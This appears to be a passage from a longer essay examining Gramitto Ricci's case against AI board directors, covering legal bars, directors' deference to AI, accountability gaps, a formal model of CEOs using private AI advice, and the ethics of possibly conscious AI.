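They discussed AI that can form its own "views", and three ways a company could use it. If a board had to decide whether to merge with a rival, the AI could study the deal and advise the directors, who would then vote. It could instead vote alongside them, on what he calls a hybrid board. Or AI systems could replace the human directors.

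Companies have mostly limited AI to advising their boards. In 2024 IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced that an AI system called Aiden would attend its board meetings as an observer without a vote. Taken literally, Gramitto Ricci's objection covers Aiden too, because advice is useful only if it influences someone. He presumably means that directors should not follow a machine without forming their own judgment, a requirement much harder to enforce than a rule about who may vote.

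### The legal bar

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so no AI system can currently hold a board seat there. Gramitto Ricci calls Delaware's corporate law "arguably the corporate law the rest of the world looks at". The rule is not itself an argument against AI directors, and the state's legislature could change it.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Corporate Decision-Making at Board Level* reports that other countries' laws also assume human decision-makers, and that only a handful of companies worldwide have tried to appoint a robo-director. The best known is a Hong Kong venture capital firm that appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board in 2014. Kamalnath (2020), in *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*, writes that the firm let Vital vote at board meetings. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called this a gimmick, no different from having the board vote on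 the algorithm's suggestion. If he was right, a suggestion that directors always follow is as powerful as a vote, and Delaware's rule doesn't restrict suggestions.

Some countries allow one company to serve as a director of another. Gramitto Ricci replies that human beings would still sit in the boardroom. That is correct, but a firm selling board services could send an employee to vote however its software recommended. Kamalnath gives a better reason to treat such a firm differently from an AI director. Under existing law, shareholders can hold a company liable for breaching its duties, but not an AI system.

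Lawmakers could remove this difficulty by making AI systems legal persons, an idea that the European Parliament raised in a 2017 resolution. Enriques and Zetzsche report in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020) that Gramitto Ricci argued against the idea in his article. Kamalnath cites the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who wrote in 1992 that the question is which rights and duties the entity can and should have. Even if an AI director had a duty to compensate shareholders, those who sued it could not collect anything if it had no money of its own.

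Readers have drawn different lessons from Gramitto Ricci's comparison of AI directors with Roman slaves. Enriques and Zetzsche read him as arguing that the Roman law of slavery may offer a model for AI directors. But Kamalnath quotes a 2018 working paper in which Gramitto Ricci considered how Roman law shielded co-owners from most of a slave's business debts. He wrote that applying the same policy to AI directors would free the company from liability for anything they did, which he called "too one-sided to ever be workable".

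### Deference to the machine

Gramitto Ricci's next argument would still apply if the law changed. He sees a "considerable risk" that human directors on a hybrid board would align their views with those of the AI directors, because they would not want to disagree with something so intelligent.

A hypothetical vote shows the possible effect. Six humans and three AI systems sit on a board. The humans favor a merger by 5 to 1 and all three AI directors oppose it, so it passes by 5 to 4. Then one of the five humans concludes that the AI directors' votes must reflect something she missed, and she switches her vote, so the merger fails by 5 to 4.

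| Board | For | Against | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI directors vote, no human defers | 5 | 4 | Passes |
| Three AI directors vote, one human defers | 4 | 5 | Fails |
| AI only advises, one human defers | 4 | 2 | Passes |
| AI only advises, two humans defer | 3 | 3 | Fails without a majority |

Taking away the machines' votes therefore helps less than one might expect, because blocking the merger then takes two humans who defer to the machines instead of one.

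In the interview, Gramitto Ricci worries that directors would defer to AI, but he offers no data. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, describe experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which participants largely stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI answer was available. They answered far more questions, got them right less often and became much more confident. This supports his worry, though directors usually have colleagues and lawyers to consult. Kamalnath cites contrary evidence from a 2019 Deloitte article, written before chatbots became ordinary office tools, in which most of the directors interviewed seemed hesitant to use advanced technology at all.

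Kamalnath's main reply is that directors already defer too much, to the chief executive and to each other. Independent directors, who are supposed to check the managers, often belong to the same social circles and hesitate to challenge people they regard as friends. They may also have too little time to read what management sends them. In an Australian case, *ASIC v Healey*, directors complained that crucial information was lost in a very large pack of board papers. An AI system could find that information, and social ties would not keep it from challenging anyone. A director with private doubts could also use its recommendation as an excuse to speak.

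The director who switched her vote may have deferred to the machine instead of using her own judgment, or she may have doubted the merger all along and finally felt able to say so. The vote is 5 to 4 against the merger in both cases. One way to find out which happened is to ask her to explain her vote without mentioning the machine.

Kamalnath would make that easier by requiring AI systems to give reasons, an idea taken from cancer treatment. At Manipal Hospital in India, a team of doctors typically needed a day or more to choose a treatment, while IBM's Watson system recommended treatments in two minutes and cited studies to support them. In one case it ranked an oral drug first, where doctors usually think of chemotherapy. The doctors could read the studies and decide for themselves. They had good reason to check, because IBM's internal documents revealed that Watson had sometimes recommended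 "unsafe and incorrect" treatments.

Directors would find such checking harder, because there are no clinical trials for mergers and a current language model can write a persuasive explanation for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one. Kamalnath's rule that AI should advise while directors decide and remain liable is still the most practical answer to Gramitto Ricci's worry, but it depends on directors being willing to check the advice.

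### A void of accountability

Suppose the rival had offered $50 a share, and the shares fell from $40 to $30 after the board rejected the offer. Angry shareholders look for someone to blame. Four directors voted for the merger and five voted against. Three of the five were AI systems, which have no savings or careers to lose and, as far as anyone knows, feel no regret. Of the two humans who voted against, one had her own reasons and the other switched her vote to follow the AI systems. That switch decided the result, but she can argue that she relied on the best analysis available.

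Gramitto Ricci warns of a "void of accountability" in such cases. He argues in the Forbes interview that a conscience makes people deal with the value of their actions, and that consciousness lets them anticipate and experience their effects. He considers those who can do these things more accountable.

The contrast with human directors is weaker in court than it sounds, because under the business judgment rule, as Kamalnath explains, directors who act in good faith are not liable for mere errors of judgment. All six humans could probably have rejected the merger without owing damages. Resnick gives a real example in *The Independence Illusion*, a May 2026 post on an Oxford law blog. The board of Jack Dorsey's company Block spent $300 million on Tidal, a struggling music service owned by his friend Jay-Z. The court called the deal "a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders'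 suit. Gramitto Ricci's argument therefore has to rest mostly on consequences outside court, such as a director losing her reputation or her seat, or worrying about her decision.

Resnick thinks human directors are the problem. Managers have a say in who joins the board, so even a director with no financial ties to them owes them something from the start. He takes up Zhaoyi Li's proposal to seat AI systems as independent directors with votes, since they have no friends to please and no board seats to protect. He accepts that these systems may reflect their designers' biases. But he argues that people can test and correct software, and that AI directors should be compared with the directors companies have now.

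A fair comparison between AI and human boards considers the actual flaws of both. Enriques and Zetzsche use the term "tech nirvana fallacy" for comparing failure-prone humans with supposedly perfect machines. Somebody has to choose the software, set its goals and control what information it gets. If the chief executive chose the three AI directors and would have lost his job in the merger, their votes against it may in effect be his. Resnick's own premise supports this concern, because if selection by management makes a human director dependent, it can do the same to a program. Testing the software helps only if the testers don't answer to management either.

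Technology therefore shifts agency costs without removing them. Enriques and Zetzsche want boards to assign a committee to oversee this technology, and companies to disclose how they govern it. These measures are modest, but with them the shareholders in the example would at least know who had chosen the machines.

Some of their other objections are now dated. They argued that a yes-or-no algorithm could not handle unclear law, and that compliance tools had learned from the unrepresentative emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Current language models can weigh conflicting considerations and discuss a case that no rule quite covers. The objection about conflicts of interest has held up better, because a more capable AI director would be more useful to a chief executive with a hidden motive.

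The accountability void is also smaller if the people behind the software can be held responsible. A court could look to whoever chose the software, and a legislature could make its supplier liable. Resnick compares AI directors to auditors, whom Congress made more accountable after Enron. But auditors are people and firms with licenses and money to lose, so they are more like the software's supplier than the AI director.

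Alon-Beck suggested compulsory insurance. Gramitto Ricci replied that insurance can repair damage afterwards, whereas accountability should also prevent it. He dismisses the idea too quickly. An insurer can charge more for risky software or refuse to cover an untested system, and both would prevent some harm. But a company with generous cover has less reason to be careful.

His stronger point is the moral one that no insurance payment makes anyone face the value of what they did. Some shareholders would care about that, but a pensioner who has just lost a quarter of her investment might reasonably prefer the payment.

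### AI advice outside the boardroom

Gramitto Ricci pictured a machine that addresses the whole board. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Ferreira and Li instead consider one that advises the chief executive in private. Their results come from a mathematical model, with no data from actual boards.

In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. If she can't, she may ask the board for help. The board will often get the answer right, but her request also reveals her weakness, and an independent board may replace her. She asks only if

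(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B

where 1 − η is the chance that the board gets the answer right, w is her bonus if the deal succeeds, B is what keeping her job is worth to her, and π is the chance that the board is tough enough to fire her. The left side is her expected reward for asking, and the right side is what she gets by keeping quiet.

AI makes keeping quiet more attractive to the chief executive. If it can solve a share κ of the problems she cannot, the right side rises to κw + B, because she may now earn the bonus without admitting to anyone that she couldn't solve the problem herself. Shareholders who still want her to consult the board have to make the board friendlier by lowering π. Ferreira and Li illustrate this with a board that solves 60% of the problems and an AI system that solves 20% of those she cannot. Given their other parameter values, π falls from 50% to about 28%. Weak chief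 executives then keep their jobs longer, and the company loses value.

The company may gain overall if AI also makes the chief executive better at her own work, but the board still becomes less independent. Giving the directors their own AI helps somewhat, but AI would have to improve their abilities considerably more than hers to reverse the effect.

This result is partly compatible with Kamalnath's optimism. AI might help existing directors think for themselves while also leading shareholders to appoint friendlier directors next time. The model depends, however, on the board giving better advice than the AI system. If AI gave better advice than the board, the chief executive would have no reason to ask the directors for help, and a friendly board would no longer serve its purpose in the model.

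Ferreira and Li write that companies still rarely let AI agents analyze complex business decisions on their own. In a survey they cite, only 54% of respondents at the most advanced adopters were pursuing uses in which AI both decides and acts. But an agent can affect a board without that much freedom, since it can already gather the figures, value a target company and draft the paper that the directors read before they vote. Gramitto Ricci feared that directors would not dare to contradict a machine. With today's agents, directors may follow a machine without knowing that it was involved, and a rule that directors must be human does not prevent this.

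### The risk of suffering

Alon-Beck also asked what would happen if AI did develop a conscience and consciousness, which would seem to answer the complaint about accountability. Gramitto Ricci replied that such a system might suffer, and that "uber-intelligence could lead to uber-suffering". He quoted his own article's claim that no benefit of AI, in boardrooms or elsewhere, "could be worth the risk that artificial agents could suffer". He considered any risk of exploitative relations between natural and artificial beings equally unacceptable.

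Gramitto Ricci argues both that an AI director without a conscience and consciousness cannot properly answer for its decisions, and that it would be wrong to risk creating one that had them. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about self-aware AI. He argues that once AI has self-awareness, agency and a unique intelligence, the law could make it a legal person, as it did with business firms, and it could serve as a director.

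In the interview, Gramitto Ricci attributes the warning about suffering to philosophers but doesn't name any. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes a similar case in *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, where he calls for a ban on all AI research until people can be sure that conscious machines will not have hellish lives. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) adds that merely being conscious is liable to bring suffering, and blames those who design and build the system.

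No experiment with boards could settle this moral claim, but in its absolute form it would also condemn having children. Parents knowingly create conscious beings who will suffer at times, and few people think that no benefit could justify it. The worry about exploitation is easier to defend. People raise a child to have a life of her own, whereas a company would create a conscious director to work for its shareholders, probably with no right to resign.

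It may also be possible to avoid both of his objections. Gramitto Ricci says that consciousness allows people to anticipate and experience the effects of their actions, but anticipation does not seem to require experience. A program can estimate how many people a merger would put out of work without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything about it. Software that cannot suffer might therefore prevent some of the harm he wants accountability to prevent, although nobody has a reliable test for whether a system feels.

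### Later work on AI

Gramitto Ricci returned to the subject on Fordham's Bite-Sized Business Law podcast, in an episode his CV dates to 21 May 2024. The episode notes suggest that his position had barely changed. They list why AI cannot be held accountable, why he is so concerned about it becoming sentient, and why there will always be a place for humans in the boardroom. They also mention an "AI Governance Nirvana" that could address agency costs, so he evidently discussed the attractions too. He and the host, Amy Martella, also discussed whether lawmakers were likely to allow AI on boards, and whether being open about its use would overcome the legal obstacles.

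Sources differ on the date of the Spanish translation. An Ecuadorian library catalogue dates "Agentes artificiales en las juntas corporativas" to 2024. The title matches Gramitto Ricci's, but the catalogue lists the work under Carlos A. Carrillo, who was probably the translator. The Quito law journal that arranged the translation also published Warneke's *Directors in the Loop?* (2024), on responsible corporate governance in the era of AI. The translation fits the special issue that Gramitto Ricci was guest-editing for the journal, though the catalogue does not identify the issue in which it appeared.

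His other AI work from this period includes a 2024 paper with the non-profit Responsible AI Institute and a course, "Corporate Governance & Technology". His known papers from 2025 are about shareholders and public influence on companies. He had published no new article on AI directors by early December 2026.
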